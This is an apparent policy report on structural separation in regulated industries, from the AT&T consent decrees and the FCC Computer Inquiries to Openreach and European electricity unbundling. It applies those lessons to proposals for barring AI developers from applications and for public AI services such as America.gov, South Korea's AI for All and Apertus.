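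The January 1956 settlement, a consent decree, let AT&T keep Western Electric. In return, AT&T had to license its existing patents free of charge and stay out of every business except telecommunications. The trade magazine Broadcasting Telecasting reported that AT&T's president called the terms "severe" but was pleased that the links between Bell's manufacturing, research and telephone companies "remain intact".

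*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) studied how other inventors used the 7,820 Bell patents, 1.3 percent of all unexpired American patents, by counting how often other companies' new patents cited them. Over the first five years these citations rose by 17 percent, or about 1,000. Young companies, small companies and individual inventors accounted for more than two-thirds of the increase. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, later said that the lawsuit had allowed independent chip makers "to really get started".

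Almost all of the increase came from outside telecommunications, although the lawsuit had been about telephone equipment. Other manufacturers could now copy Bell's telephones, but the free patents were worth little to them because Bell's local companies still refused to connect any telephone that Western Electric hadn't made.

The 17 percent gain elsewhere was probably due mainly to the free licences, although the market bar took effect at the same time. In the journal version of the study, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) compared citations to Bell's patents with citations to closely matched patents that belonged to other companies. A maker of hearing aids that stopped worrying in 1956 that Bell would enter its market would have had more reason to invent, whether it built on Bell's patents or on someone else's. The bar should therefore have raised citations to both groups, so the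 comparison would largely cancel out its effect.

The bar may have contributed more to another of their results, a 25 percent rise in patenting in fields where the decree had freed Bell patents, relative to similar fields where it had not. Bell was presumably more likely to enter fields in which it already held patents, so the bar removed a larger threat there. But Bell hadn't been active in those markets before the decree, so the bar removed only a potential competitor, and nobody knows how much that mattered.

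The decree also let others use the results of research that Bell had already paid for. A permanent rule of this kind, such as requiring AI developers to publish the weights of every new model, would also reduce the reward for future research.

### The Computer Inquiries

By the late 1960s, telephone companies were using computers to run their networks, and businesses were using telephone lines to reach distant computers. The FCC regulated communications but not data processing, so it had to decide which category each service belonged to. The answer was especially important to AT&T because the 1956 decree confined it to regulated communications.

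The FCC first tried separation in Computer I, which it adopted by four votes to three on 18 March 1971. Under this policy of "maximum separation", telephone companies could sell data processing only through subsidiaries with their own accounts, officers and operating staff, according to History of Computer Communications. The decree barred AT&T from selling it even through a subsidiary.

Computer I failed because the FCC couldn't maintain the boundary between communications and data processing. In the mid-1970s AT&T wanted to offer the Dataspeed 40/4, a terminal that could store and edit data before sending it. IBM objected that this was data processing. The FCC's staff agreed, but the commissioners later overruled them. In *Computer & Communications Industry Ass'n v. Federal Communications Commission* (1982), the D.C. Circuit reviewed the next set of rules and explained that the FCC had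 stopped trying to classify services this way because the two technologies had become too intertwined.

Computer II (1980) instead distinguished basic service, which meant carrying information from one place to another, from enhanced service, which meant anything beyond that, such as storing a message or searching a database. Telephone companies still had to offer basic service to everyone on equal terms, but the FCC stopped regulating the prices of enhanced services. According to GAO, the auditing office of Congress, the FCC also lifted the separation requirement for every company except AT&T, the only one it considered dominant.

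AT&T could now sell enhanced services, but only through a subsidiary that owned no transmission lines and rented them at published prices. The subsidiary needed its own officers, accounts, maintenance staff and advertising. The FCC forbade the subsidiary and the telephone business to write software for each other. Whenever AT&T told the subsidiary about certain network changes, it had to tell competitors too.

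In Computer III (1986) the FCC concluded that the drawbacks of separation outweighed its benefits. Separation forced the local Bell companies, by then independent of AT&T, to duplicate staff and equipment, and kept them from freely marketing telephone and enhanced services together. The FCC replaced the requirement for separate subsidiaries with rules resembling a neutrality rule. Each Bell company had to give competitors network access comparable to that of its own services, and to sell the functions of its network individually.

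It also had to follow new accounting rules, because regulators set telephone prices to cover costs. If a Bell company had bought a $10 million computer for its voicemail service and recorded it as telephone equipment, telephone customers would have paid for it through higher bills. The company could then have undercut any voicemail rival that had to buy its own computer. Economists call this cross-subsidy. A separate subsidiary makes it harder to hide, while accounting rules rely on someone checking the books.

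In 1990 the Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, overturned Computer III because the FCC couldn't point to anything that had changed since 1983, when it found that the Bell companies could still shift costs. The court did agree that separation had raised prices, driven some enhanced services off the market and kept others from appearing, and it accepted that the access rules would protect competitors from discrimination.

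In the FCC's *Computer III Remand Proceedings* (1990), the commission proposed to restore its policy with stricter accounting, and it cited some results. Independent auditors checked the telephone companies' cost allocations, and the FCC compared the companies with one another to find suspicious figures. In 1989 and 1990, its staff removed about $214 million from the companies' basic charges because the costs belonged to unregulated wiring work. The rules evidently caught some cross-subsidy, though the amount also suggests that the companies had plenty of opportunity for it.

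The Ninth Circuit rejected part of the FCC's Computer III policy in 1994. Twelve years after the original decision, the FCC was still inviting comments on whether its safeguards worked, in *Computer III Further Remand Proceedings* (1998). Litigation could similarly delay a neutrality rule for AI, particularly if the rule required regulators to divide a developer's training costs between its API and its chatbot.

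### The break-up of the Bell System

The Justice Department sued AT&T again in 1974, accusing it of using its control of local telephone lines to shut out competing long-distance companies and equipment makers. William Baxter, who led the department's antitrust division from 1981, resisted pressure to settle from the Defense Department and the rest of the Reagan administration. In January 1982, AT&T agreed to a break-up.

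On 1 January 1984 AT&T gave up its 22 local telephone companies, which became seven regional companies. It kept the long-distance business, Western Electric and Bell Laboratories, and the new decree freed it from the 1956 bar. AT&T then bought the computer maker NCR in 1991 for more than $7 billion to try to become a computer company, but gave it up five years later, so customers may not have lost much while AT&T was barred from computing.

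The decree barred the regional companies from providing long-distance or information services or manufacturing telecommunications equipment "directly or indirectly or through any affiliated enterprise". Harold Greene, the judge who supervised the decree, quoted this clause in *United States v. Western Elec. Co., Inc* (1987). Each regional company still had a monopoly over local lines, so without these bars it could have favoured its own businesses as AT&T had. The decree also required the companies to connect every long-distance carrier on equal terms.

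Greene's court relaxed the bar on information services in 1988 and lifted it in 1991. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 replaced the rest of the decree and let the regional companies apply to the FCC to sell long-distance service in their own territories.

*The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) compared technologies in which Bell had received at least five patents between 1965 and 1974 with closely related technologies in which it had not. Patenting in the two groups followed similar trends until 1981. From 1982 to 1990, inventors filed about 1,065 more patents a year in Bell's fields than the comparison would predict, an increase of 19 percent. The margin of error is wide, from 7 to 31 percent.

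Many people had feared that the break-up would ruin Bell Laboratories. To estimate how many patents Bell would have filed without it, Watzinger and Schnitzer combined the patent records of IBM, Kodak and General Electric in proportions that matched Bell's record before 1982. After the break-up, AT&T and the regional companies filed 24 percent fewer patents than this estimate. But in a similar comparison of patents that later inventors cited heavily, the companies filed about 16 more a year than estimated.

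The change in the Bell companies' buying habits helps explain the increase in patenting elsewhere. Western Electric, Bell's own manufacturer, supplied 92 percent of their equipment in 1982 and 58 percent in 1986. The number of companies making telephone equipment rose from 259 in 1982 to 403 in 1987. Free patents had done little for this industry after 1956, while the Bell companies were still buying from Western Electric. The break-up gave them a reason to buy from others. Patenting in oil technologies also rose, by about 15 percent, after the government broke up Standard Oil in 1911. Standard had used its control of oil transport against competing refiners and producers, much as Bell had used its local lines.

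This is good evidence that separation can increase innovation when milder rules have failed. But the decree combined separate ownership, a duty to treat carriers equally, and the bar on manufacturing, so the 19 percent is their joint effect. Patents are also an imperfect measure of useful products, although Watzinger and Schnitzer found that research spending in the industry rose too.

Clarence Hickman built an answering machine at Bell Laboratories in 1934, but AT&T's managers kept it secret because they thought people would make fewer calls if they feared being recorded. When AT&T wanted to sell voicemail half a century later, regulators stopped it.

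### What the delay to voicemail cost

AT&T asked the FCC in 1981 for permission to offer voicemail through its telephone exchanges. Computer II required a separate subsidiary, and AT&T said that redesigning the system to comply would take three years and add substantial costs. The FCC refused to make an exception. The 1982 decree then barred the regional companies from all information services, including voicemail. They introduced voicemail in 1990, after Greene relaxed the bar. The FCC had expected other companies to offer the service to households and small businesses in the meantime, but they never did.

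The economist Hausman (1997), in *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications*, estimated that voicemail was worth $1.27 billion a year to customers by 1994, beyond what they paid for it. He used prices and subscriptions in 18 states to estimate how demand responded to price. A 1 percent price rise reduced subscriptions by about 1.6 percent, a number that economists call the elasticity of demand. If the elasticity E is constant and one ignores the effect of income, the benefit to customers is

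spending ÷ (E − 1)

With an elasticity of 1.607, each dollar spent on voicemail brings customers about $1.65 in benefits. But the result is very sensitive to the elasticity. If the true elasticity were lower by Hausman's standard error of 0.52, each dollar would bring about $12 in benefits. At an elasticity of 1, the formula gives an infinite benefit, which is absurd.

Hausman therefore also calculated a lower bound by assuming that demand falls in a straight line as the price rises. In that case the most eager customer would be willing to pay about $13 a month for a service that cost $8. The average customer would gain half of the $5 difference, or $2.50 a month. For 16 million subscribers, that comes to $480 million a year. Ariel Pakes, an economist who criticised the statistical model in a published comment, found this simpler calculation convincing. He thought the true loss could well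 be larger, because a company selling voicemail would also have had a reason to cut the price of calls.

The total depends on the length of the delay, which Hausman puts at about ten years in one place and five to seven in another. A five-year delay would cost customers $2.4 billion at his lower bound, and a ten-year delay would cost them $12.7 billion at his main estimate. Both totals assume that voicemail would have been as popular in the early 1980s as it was a decade later, when the equipment was much cheaper. Even with a price 50 percent higher in the earlier years, Hausman found a loss of about $1 billion a year.

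In another comment, Gregory Rosston defended the regulators. He suggested that the FCC might have withheld permission to press the Bell companies to open their networks, and that the gains from competition might have exceeded the loss of voicemail. Hausman replied that this treated consumers as pawns. Neither man was neutral. Rosston worked for the FCC, and Hausman had given evidence in an FCC proceeding on local competition, the outcome of which he attacks in his paper.

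Hausman's estimate for voicemail covers the cost of both functional separation and an outright bar, because each caused part of the delay. His much larger estimate for mobile phones, about $50 billion a year, is less relevant to either policy. The FCC delayed mobile service mainly because it couldn't decide who should receive the licences, although one option it considered was excluding AT&T.

The break-up and the voicemail delay came partly from the same decree. The bar on manufacturing accompanied a surge in innovation, but the bar on information services kept voicemail, a popular product, from millions of people. Equipment makers were ready to replace Western Electric, but nobody replaced the Bell companies as sellers of voicemail to households. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* gives a more favourable example of rules on information services. It credits separation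 and non-discrimination with the growth of internet applications, which reached customers over telephone lines whose owners couldn't refuse to carry them. That is plausible, though nobody can observe how the internet would have developed without those rules.

### Railways and their coal mines

Railways in Pennsylvania owned many of the mines whose coal they carried, and independent mine owners complained that the railways treated their own coal better. In the Hepburn Act of 1906, Congress forbade railways to carry between states any goods they had produced or had any interest in, "direct or indirect". This commodities clause made exceptions for timber and for supplies a railway needed for its operations.

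The Supreme Court soon narrowed the Hepburn Act's 1906 ban on railways carrying goods they had produced or owned. In *United States v. Delaware & Hudson* (1909), it ruled that a railway could carry coal from its own mines if it sold the coal before the journey began. A railway could also carry the coal of a mining company whose shares it owned, because owning shares in a company was not the same as owning its coal.

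The Supreme Court stopped some railways from using coal companies to get around a clause meant to separate transport from production. In 1911, it treated the Lehigh Valley Railroad and its coal company as one business because the railway controlled the company so closely. The Lackawanna railway set up a coal company for its own shareholders and sold it coal at the mine under a restrictive contract, but the Court struck down that contract in 1915. In *United States v. Elgin, Joliet & Eastern Railway* (1936), however, the Court let a railway owned by U.S. Steel carry the products of other U.S. Steel companies. The clause therefore allowed one parent company to own both a railway and the producers whose goods it carried.

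A bar on AI developers could fail in the same way. If the law merely barred a company that trains models from selling applications, a parent company could put the two activities in different subsidiaries. The draft cloud bill and Jayapal's framework avoid some of this problem by restricting ownership directly. Legislators would also need to consider contracts, because a developer could sell its chatbot business to a nominally independent company, then supply it under an exclusive agreement that preserved most of the old incentives.

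### Electricity networks in Europe

In the 2000s the European Commission worried that companies that owned both power lines and power stations were favouring their own electricity. These companies also had little reason to build connections that would let in cheaper power from abroad.

The Commission wanted these companies to sell their transmission networks, a policy known as ownership unbundling. France and Germany objected, and the EU's 2009 directive let governments require a sale, have an independent company operate the network, or allow the owner to keep the network in a subsidiary with strict safeguards for its independence. France chose the last option for its national grid.

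The measured effects are mixed. *Ownership Unbundling and Investment in Electricity Markets* (Gugler, Rammerstorfer and Schmitt, 2013) studied 16 European countries and found that ownership unbundling was associated with lower total investment in electricity. More competition among generators was associated with higher investment, so the overall effect depends on how much competition unbundling creates. Gugler, Liebensteiner and Schmitt (2017) estimated that a utility of median size saved about 14 percent of its costs by combining generation with transmission. Separating the two could lose some of that saving.

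Evidence that customers pay less after separation is also weak. Hattori and Tsutsui (2004) examined 19 wealthy countries between 1987 and 1999 and found that separating generation did not necessarily lower electricity prices and might have raised them. Their data end before most of Europe's reforms. Growitsch and Stronzik (2014) studied the closely related gas industry and covered more of the European experience. They found that forcing companies to sell their gas networks had no measurable effect on prices, while requiring them to put the networks in separate subsidiaries lowered prices.

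These studies can't fully isolate the effect of separation, because governments chose when and how to separate their companies, and many opened their markets to competitors at about the same time. Still, if ownership unbundling had a large effect on prices, it should be easier to find. Some of the benefit probably came from rules that gave competitors access to the networks, which a government can impose without forcing a sale.

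### Openreach

Britain tried functional separation in telecommunications. BT, the former state monopoly, owned the lines that most of its broadband competitors needed. In 2005 the regulator, Ofcom, was considering referring BT to the competition authorities, which could have broken it up. BT offered instead to put its local network in a new division, Openreach, which opened in January 2006.

Openreach had its own offices and its own managers, whose bonuses depended on its performance rather than BT's. For its main products, it had to offer BT's retail business and that business's competitors the same prices, timescales and ordering systems. Requiring the same ordering systems was especially useful because BT had a reason to improve a slow system for everyone if its own staff had to use it.

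Competitors then grew quickly. They could rent lines from Openreach and connect them to their own equipment, and the number of lines they rented rose from well under half a million at the beginning of 2006 to more than five million three years later. But rental prices had also fallen sharply just before Openreach opened, so its creation doesn't explain all of the growth. *Unbundling the Incumbent* (Nardotto, Valletti and Verboven, 2015) found that competition over rented lines increased the number of broadband customers only in the early years, but continued to improve the quality of service. Competition from cable networks, which didn't rely on Openreach, increased both.

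Sky, TalkTalk and Vodafone complained that BT, as the owner, still decided how much Openreach could invest. Ofcom agreed with them in 2016 that BT could make investment decisions in its own interest. The next year it fined BT £42 million because Openreach had cut the compensation it owed to other telecoms companies for late installations. BT agreed to turn Openreach into a separate company with its own board, but remained its sole owner. Ofcom did not force a sale, which would have been slower and more expensive.

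Functional separation brought competitors into the market but didn't settle the dispute over investment. The equivalent dispute in AI would be over computing capacity. A developer could offer independent applications the same API and prices as its own chatbot, and still decide to build the kind of model that best suits the chatbot.

### Banks and online platforms

Jayapal and the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator both invoke the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933, which made American banks choose between taking deposits and underwriting securities. J.P. Morgan kept its deposits, and some of its partners left to found Morgan Stanley. Congress feared that banks would sell bad securities to their own customers, but the evidence that they did so is weak. Kroszner and Rajan (1994) found that securities underwritten by banks' affiliates in the 1920s defaulted less often than similar ones from independent investment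 banks. From 1987 the Federal Reserve let banks' affiliates do a growing amount of securities business, and in 1999 Congress repealed the ban on banks affiliating with securities firms. Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns were investment banks that the old law would have allowed, which is a reason to doubt that the repeal caused the financial crisis of 2008. Glass-Steagall is a poor model for barring AI developers from running services, because its main purpose was to protect depositors and the financial system, and because securities firms didn't depend on banks for an input they couldn't buy elsewhere.

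The fullest recent argument for separation is Lina Khan's *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* (2019), written before she became chair of the FTC. Khan argues that companies such as Amazon and Google have a conflict of interest when they run a marketplace and also compete in it. They can give their own products better positions, and can see which of their rivals' products are selling well and copy them. She points out that American law often dealt with such conflicts by keeping network owners out of related businesses, and thinks it was a mistake to abandon that tradition.

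Khan also defends separation on grounds other than prices. She thinks it protects innovation by independent companies, limits private power and is easier to enforce than a duty to treat everyone equally. *An Antimonopoly Approach* makes the same point about enforcement for AI, arguing that a regulator need only show that a company is in the forbidden business. The telephone rules give this limited support, because officials argued for years about whether particular services were communications or data processing, and so whether a company was in a forbidden business.

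Khan's critics say that separation would remove useful competitors. In *Antitrust and Platform Monopoly* (2021), Herbert Hovenkamp argues that breaking up large platforms often harms consumers and that courts should consider narrower remedies, such as requiring platforms to work with competitors' products. Hagiu, Teh and Wright (2022) model a platform that sells its own products alongside other companies'. They find that banning this would often help other sellers at the expense of consumers, and that rules against copying and favouritism would work better. Anderson and Bedre-Defolie (2021) view such platforms less favourably, because in their model the platform charges independent sellers higher fees to steer buyers towards its own product.

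Zhu and Liu (2018) found evidence for and against separation in Amazon's behaviour. Over ten months, Amazon began selling about 3 percent of the independent sellers' products in their sample, and it tended to choose successful ones. The affected sellers seemed less inclined to expand afterwards, but buyers paid less for shipping and demand for the products rose. An AI developer's own coding tool could likewise please current users while discouraging future start-ups, so a legislator would have to decide how much weight to give each effect.

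### How far the lessons apply to AI

Separation worked best in industries with a clear boundary between the network and the services that used it. The case for it was also stronger where technology changed slowly, prices were regulated and there was only one supplier. The table shows roughly which of these conditions held.

| Industries to be separated | Clear, stable boundary | Slow technology | Regulated prices | Single supplier |
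|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railways and coal | Yes | Yes | Yes, for transport | For many mines |
| Telephone lines and equipment | Yes | Lines yes, equipment no | Yes, for lines | Yes |
| Telephone lines and information services | No | No | Yes, for lines | Yes |
| Power lines and power stations | Yes | Yes | Yes, for lines | Yes, in each area |
| BT's lines and broadband services | Mostly | Until fibre replaced copper | Yes, for most lines | Where there was no cable |
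| Deposit banking and securities | Only at first | At first | Partly | No |
| AI models and applications | No | No | No | Only briefly, for some tasks |

*An Antimonopoly Approach* argues that the layers of AI are stable enough to regulate despite rapid technical change. This is fairly convincing for chips and cloud computing, since a company that rents out computers does much the same thing whichever model its customers run. The boundary between models and applications is far less stable, as chatbots with tools already show.

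The FCC's line in Computer II lasted longer than the one in Computer I because it defined the regulated service very narrowly. Lawmakers could similarly define basic AI service as sending text to a model and receiving its reply, with no searches, stored memories or other tools. Everything else would count as an application. But a narrow definition can delay useful services. Voicemail was cheapest to provide inside the telephone exchange, but the exchange was on the regulated side of the line, so customers waited years for it. Web search and memory may likewise work best when the developer builds them in.

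AI also changes much faster than the older networks. A copper telephone line stayed useful for decades, so a rule that took ten years to settle could still do some good. A delay as long as the one customers faced for voicemail would span several generations of AI models. Milder rules can also take too long to settle, as the twelve-year dispute over Computer III suggests. A required notice period before cut-offs would stay useful longer than detailed rules on which functions a developer must sell, because it doesn't depend on how the models work.

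No regulator sets the prices of AI models, so one of the main reasons for separating the Bell System does not apply to AI developers. Baxter believed that price regulation encouraged companies to monopolise other markets. A telephone company that could not charge more for local calls could still profit by selling its own equipment to the same customers. It could also shift the costs of a new business onto regulated telephone bills, which an AI developer does not have. A legislature that capped API prices would create the same incentive, and might then have to require separation too. Competition that keeps API prices low can create a similar incentive.

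AI also has more than one supplier. In 1980, a competing long-distance company could reach a household only through its one telephone line. Most application makers can choose among several AI developers, and even those that need the best model for a difficult task may depend on one developer for only a few months. If that dependence became permanent, AI would be much more like the Bell System, and the evidence from the 1984 break-up would be more relevant.

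In one respect AI is better suited to separation than the telephone industry was. Households had to wait for voicemail because nobody else supplied it, but independent companies already make chatbots and coding tools. If developers had to leave these markets, users could switch to other products the same day, though many would prefer the ones they had lost. Watzinger and Schnitzer found that companies with patenting experience produced 63 percent of the increase in patents after the Bell break-up. The presence of capable competitors makes separation less risky, but it also suggests that developers haven't yet shut them out.

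Computer II imposed separation only on AT&T, and legislators could prepare for a change in these conditions by making an AI law similarly selective. The law could apply to a developer only once application makers had been unable to replace its models for, say, two years. No developer would clearly meet that test today, and one that came close would have a strong reason to keep supplying its customers.

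## The case for keeping governments out of AI services

The main argument for restricting AI developers is that they control models their rivals need, which is rarely true of governments. Opponents of state-run AI services instead argue that a public seller competes unfairly, that private firms already supply what people need, and that the state can't keep pace with the technology. They also argue that a state-run assistant gives officials power over what citizens hear and knowledge of what they ask.

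These claims call for different remedies. Unfair competition calls for equal terms, such as requiring a public seller to cover its costs. Whoever sets the budget can decide whether to fund a service that duplicates private ones or falls behind them. Official influence over answers calls for disclosure or independent control. Anyone who wants a complete ban also has to show that these remedies would fail or cost more than the public service is worth.

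Opponents of this view support a public option that would compete with private services. Sitaraman and Pascal, in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, want the American government to build data centres, train models on them and hire the staff to do it. In *Build AI by the People, for the People* (2023), the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders similarly propose a publicly funded model, under political oversight, that small businesses and non-profits could use to build their own products.

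### Running a service and owning a developer

Much of the recent American debate is about ownership. Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) responds to Senator Bernie Sanders' plan for a 50 percent public stake in large AI companies, and to reports that Trump administration officials had discussed shares or profit-sharing with OpenAI and Anthropic. Thierer expects state ownership to weaken competition, reward companies with political connections, slow the United States in its race with other countries and threaten free speech. His best evidence of interference comes from the steel industry, where the administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. He thinks officials could press an AI company about its model's answers in the same way.

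Huddleston and DeHaven (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, also oppose the senator's plan, arguing that policy on a new technology shouldn't start by presuming government control. But the plan has support beyond the left. A later R Street Institute commentary describes President Trump as an ally of the idea.

These objections to nationalisation don't automatically support a bar on public services. A government could own half of OpenAI without running a chatbot, and it could also run one without a stake in any developer. Thierer's warning that officials would pick winners applies more to subsidies than to running services, and barring governments from running services would push them towards subsidies.

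If the senator's plan passed, barring companies with a public stake of 50 percent or more from running AI services would shut down ChatGPT. Barring only companies with a public stake above 50 percent would exempt OpenAI but still apply to Swisscom, a telecom company that is 51 percent owned by the Swiss state.

### Three public services and who runs them

America.gov, the US government's chatbot, opened on 29 September 2026. The National Design Studio, a White House unit that redesigns federal websites, built it, and the General Services Administration hosts it. An executive order requires agencies to connect to it any online public service that reaches more than 100,000 users in a year, according to ExecutiveGov's *Trump Launches America.gov Federal Services Portal* (2026). For now the chatbot mainly answers questions and provides links. The studio's chief information officer, Mary Bati,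 expects passport applications to start going through it in December and to be open to most Americans by the end of 2027, according to FedScoop's *Next up for America.gov*. She stresses that the State Department will still decide who gets a passport.

South Korea's AI for All is much broader. The science ministry chose three consortia from six applicants, as Nam reports, and supplied them with 512 Nvidia B200 GPUs for 2026. All 52 million citizens are to get free, unlimited use of a general chatbot, and The Business Times' *South Korea bets free AI can loosen ChatGPT’s grip* says that no government has tried anything on this scale. The services are also supposed to make bookings, payments and applications for their users. They are due to open to the public on December 15, and Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea’s ‘AI for all’ launches Dec. 15* says the companies are still completing final checks.

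Switzerland concentrated on developing the model. Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, trained Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025. They published the weights, the training data and the methods, and commercial developers almost never publish all three. Swisscom sells access to Apertus to businesses, and a non-profit called Public AI offers it to individuals on donated computers.

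| | America.gov | AI for All | Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who trains the models | Google and SpaceX | Mainly Korean companies, such as Kakao and LG | Public universities and the national computing centre |
| Who runs the service | Federal agencies | Three private consortia | Swisscom and a non-profit |
| Who pays | Federal taxpayers | The consortia, with state GPUs in 2026 and subsidies from 2027 | Taxpayers for training, customers and donors for use |
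| Who answers for errors | Unsettled for the chatbot; agencies for decisions on applications | Unsettled between the state and the companies | Mostly whoever runs the model |

A bar on direct operation would close America.gov but would not affect South Korea's far larger intervention in the market. Swisscom would have to stop selling AI services, but Switzerland could still train models with public money.

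Governments commonly combine their own work on AI with that of companies. *The Global Rise of Public AI* (Sitaraman and Parek, 2025) compares the United States, China, the European Union, Britain, India, Japan, Canada, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, and sorts their efforts into four models: outsourced provision, networked collaboration, state-corporate fusion and public options. These governments differ in how much they depend on companies and how much they can do themselves, so a single rule against public AI would affect each of them differently.

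Responsibility for an AI service's mistakes is the least settled issue here, and the state may well be harder to hold to account than a company. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a retired Navy welder lost six months of disability pension after following a federal employee's wrong advice about how much he could earn. The Supreme Court held that bad advice couldn't entitle him to money the law didn't allow. Courts would probably rule the same way against someone who missed out on a benefit because America.gov gave them wrong information. By contrast, a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada pay a passenger in 2024 after its chatbot gave him wrong information about refunds. A legislature could remove this difference by making agencies honour what their chatbots tell people, at least on deadlines and fees.

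### Unfair advantages

Competitive neutrality is the usual answer to complaints about a public seller's advantages. In 2021 the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted a recommendation advising governments to apply competition law equally to public and private firms, avoid favouring either through taxes, loans or regulation, and limit payments for public-service duties to what those duties cost.

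Cheap borrowing is the easiest advantage to measure. Suppose a city and a start-up each spend $10 million on servers that last five years. If the start-up's investors require 12 percent a year, the servers have to earn about $2.77 million annually. A city that borrows at 4 percent needs only $2.25 million, or 19 percent less. Part of that saving comes from shifting risk to taxpayers, who will repay the lenders even if nobody uses the servers. A neutrality rule could make the city set its prices as if it paid 12 percent.

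This advantage would matter much more for a city that owned a data centre than for a service like America.gov, which uses other companies' models and has comparatively little equipment to finance. Exemption from profits tax also gives little advantage over rivals such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which have been losing money and so owe little or no such tax.

A government can also offer a service free for as long as taxpayers tolerate it. Private chatbots have free versions too, but their owners expect to profit eventually. A start-up that sells help with benefit applications for $5 a month might survive a temporary price war with OpenAI and still fail against a permanent free service. Keeping separate accounts for the government service would reveal the subsidy but wouldn't save the start-up, and it isn't obvious that the start-up should be saved if the free service is as good.

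The OECD's financial remedies don't address the government's most serious advantage, which is control over access to its own services. Only the State Department can issue an American passport, and it decides which software may submit an application. If it allows only America.gov to do so, a private assistant can explain the form but can't file it. The government would then be using control of an essential input to favour its own application, as critics accuse AI developers of doing. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) accepts electronic tax returns from any software company it has approved, and the State Department could do the same for passport applications. That would help private assistants more than a bar on America.gov, because a bar wouldn't by itself oblige any agency to open its systems.

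A public operator may also write the rules for its competitors. South Korea's science ministry sponsors AI for All and also administers the AI Basic Act, the country's main law on AI. The ministry has an interest in the success of three consortia and authority over companies that compete with them. Moving regulation to an independent agency would reduce this conflict, but barring governments from running AI services would not, since the ministry doesn't run any.

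### Whether private firms already meet the need

Many South Koreans already used AI before their government intervened. TechRadar's *‘Other governments will be watching this closely’* reports that ChatGPT has 23.45 million monthly users there, or about 45 percent of the population, while Gemini has 8.45 million and Claude has 2.41 million. About a quarter of South Koreans pay for AI and more than 20 million use free versions, according to the Taiwanese newspaper UDN's *南韓打造全民AI！年底推出 免費、不限用量*.

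The ministry answers that free versions are unreliable because foreign companies can limit them or raise prices whenever they like. That worry is reasonable, but it is more about dependence on foreign suppliers than unmet need, and it explains why Korean models have to make up at least half of the new service. A plan to help people who can't afford AI would instead concentrate on them, and it could let them choose any provider.

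The obvious alternative is vouchers for a private service, which would stay legal under a bar but are expensive at list prices. If three-quarters of South Koreans don't pay for AI, giving each of them a $20 monthly subscription would cost about $9.4 billion a year. UDN puts all of the government's AI-related spending for 2026 at about $7.2 billion. The 512 GPUs probably cost a few tens of millions of dollars. This comparison overstates the public programme's advantage, because the consortia are paying for much of it, their services may be worse than a $20 subscription, and a government buying in bulk would get a discount. Even so, a finance ministry would understandably prefer GPUs.

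Private companies have less reason to serve people who are costly to reach. SK Telecom's consortium plans agents that work by phone call and text message for people who struggle with apps, according to The Korea Times' *Korea to provide free AI agents for all citizens through messenger, texts* (2026). Sitaraman and Pascal argue more generally that technology companies have spent billions of dollars on choosing which videos and advertisements to show people, and far less on improving veterans' benefits, because advertising is more profitable.

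America.gov serves a neglected purpose, but so far it adds little to what people already have. In *America.gov*, Moynihan, who studies the time and effort people spend dealing with government, suspects that anyone could get similar results by telling an ordinary chatbot to use credible government sources. He distinguishes the effort of finding out about a programme from the effort of completing the paperwork, and the chatbot currently reduces only the first. Reducing the second would be far more useful, since the White House estimates that Americans spend 10 billion hours a year on federal paperwork, and no company can reduce it without the agencies' cooperation.

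The claim that private firms already meet the need is therefore more convincing against a free general chatbot than against one that handles government business. John Park, an engineer at the start-up AGI, Inc., makes roughly this distinction in TechRadar. He thinks it irrational for a state to pay for a rival to ChatGPT, but wants AI in its call centres, benefit applications and tax help. A bar on every public AI service would also forbid the uses he supports.

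A law that stopped public bodies from running Apertus for end users would preserve two of its benefits, because they come from training and publishing the model. Apertus's developers trained it on more than 1,000 languages, including Swiss German and Romansh, which has only tens of thousands of speakers. Researchers can also inspect its training data to see exactly what it learned from, which no leading commercial model allows.

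### Keeping pace with the technology

Governments have a poor record with large software projects, and AI changes faster than most software. Sitaraman and Pascal accept the record but blame it on outsourcing. They argue that years of contracting out produced expensive consultants, the failed 2013 launch of the health-insurance website, and agencies with too few staff who could judge what they were buying. On this view, governments will learn to buy AI well only if some of their own staff build it.

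Renting a model makes the problem much smaller. The Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal employment, released a chatbot that uses an OpenAI model to answer questions about the federal workforce. It took about three months to build, according to FedScoop's *OPM launches beta AI chatbot for federal workforce data* (2026). An agency that rents can switch models when a better one appears, as a start-up does.

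Britain was slower to release a chatbot. Its Government Digital Service tested GOV.UK Chat in late 2023, and nearly 70 percent of the users surveyed found the answers useful. The service decided the answers weren't accurate enough for an official website, and it didn't add the chatbot to the government's app until May 2026. A private company would probably have released it sooner. But people expect a government website to be right about their taxes, so some of the delay may have been worthwhile.

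Governments would find it harder to train a model that competes at the frontier. The larger version of Apertus has 70 billion parameters and was well behind the best closed models when it was released. The American projects that Sitaraman and Pascal praise as steps towards public AI also depended on private computing. The pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computers and data, ran partly on contributions from the dominant AI companies. The Energy Department's AI initiative had a budget request of $455 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have each lost more than that in a year. A government that wanted the best model in the world would have to spend far more than the initiative requested.

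Operating costs could also outgrow a public budget, especially when assistants begin to act for their users. If each of South Korea's 512 GPUs produces 5,000 tokens a second, together they produce about 221 billion a day. Kakao alone hopes to have 10 million monthly users by the end of 2027. If that many people each receive ten 400-token replies a day, they use 40 billion tokens, well within that capacity. If they each instead give an agent three tasks a day at 20,000 tokens per task, they use 600 billion, more than the GPUs can produce. The consortia also have their own chips, but a promise of unlimited use will be much harder to keep for agents than for chat.

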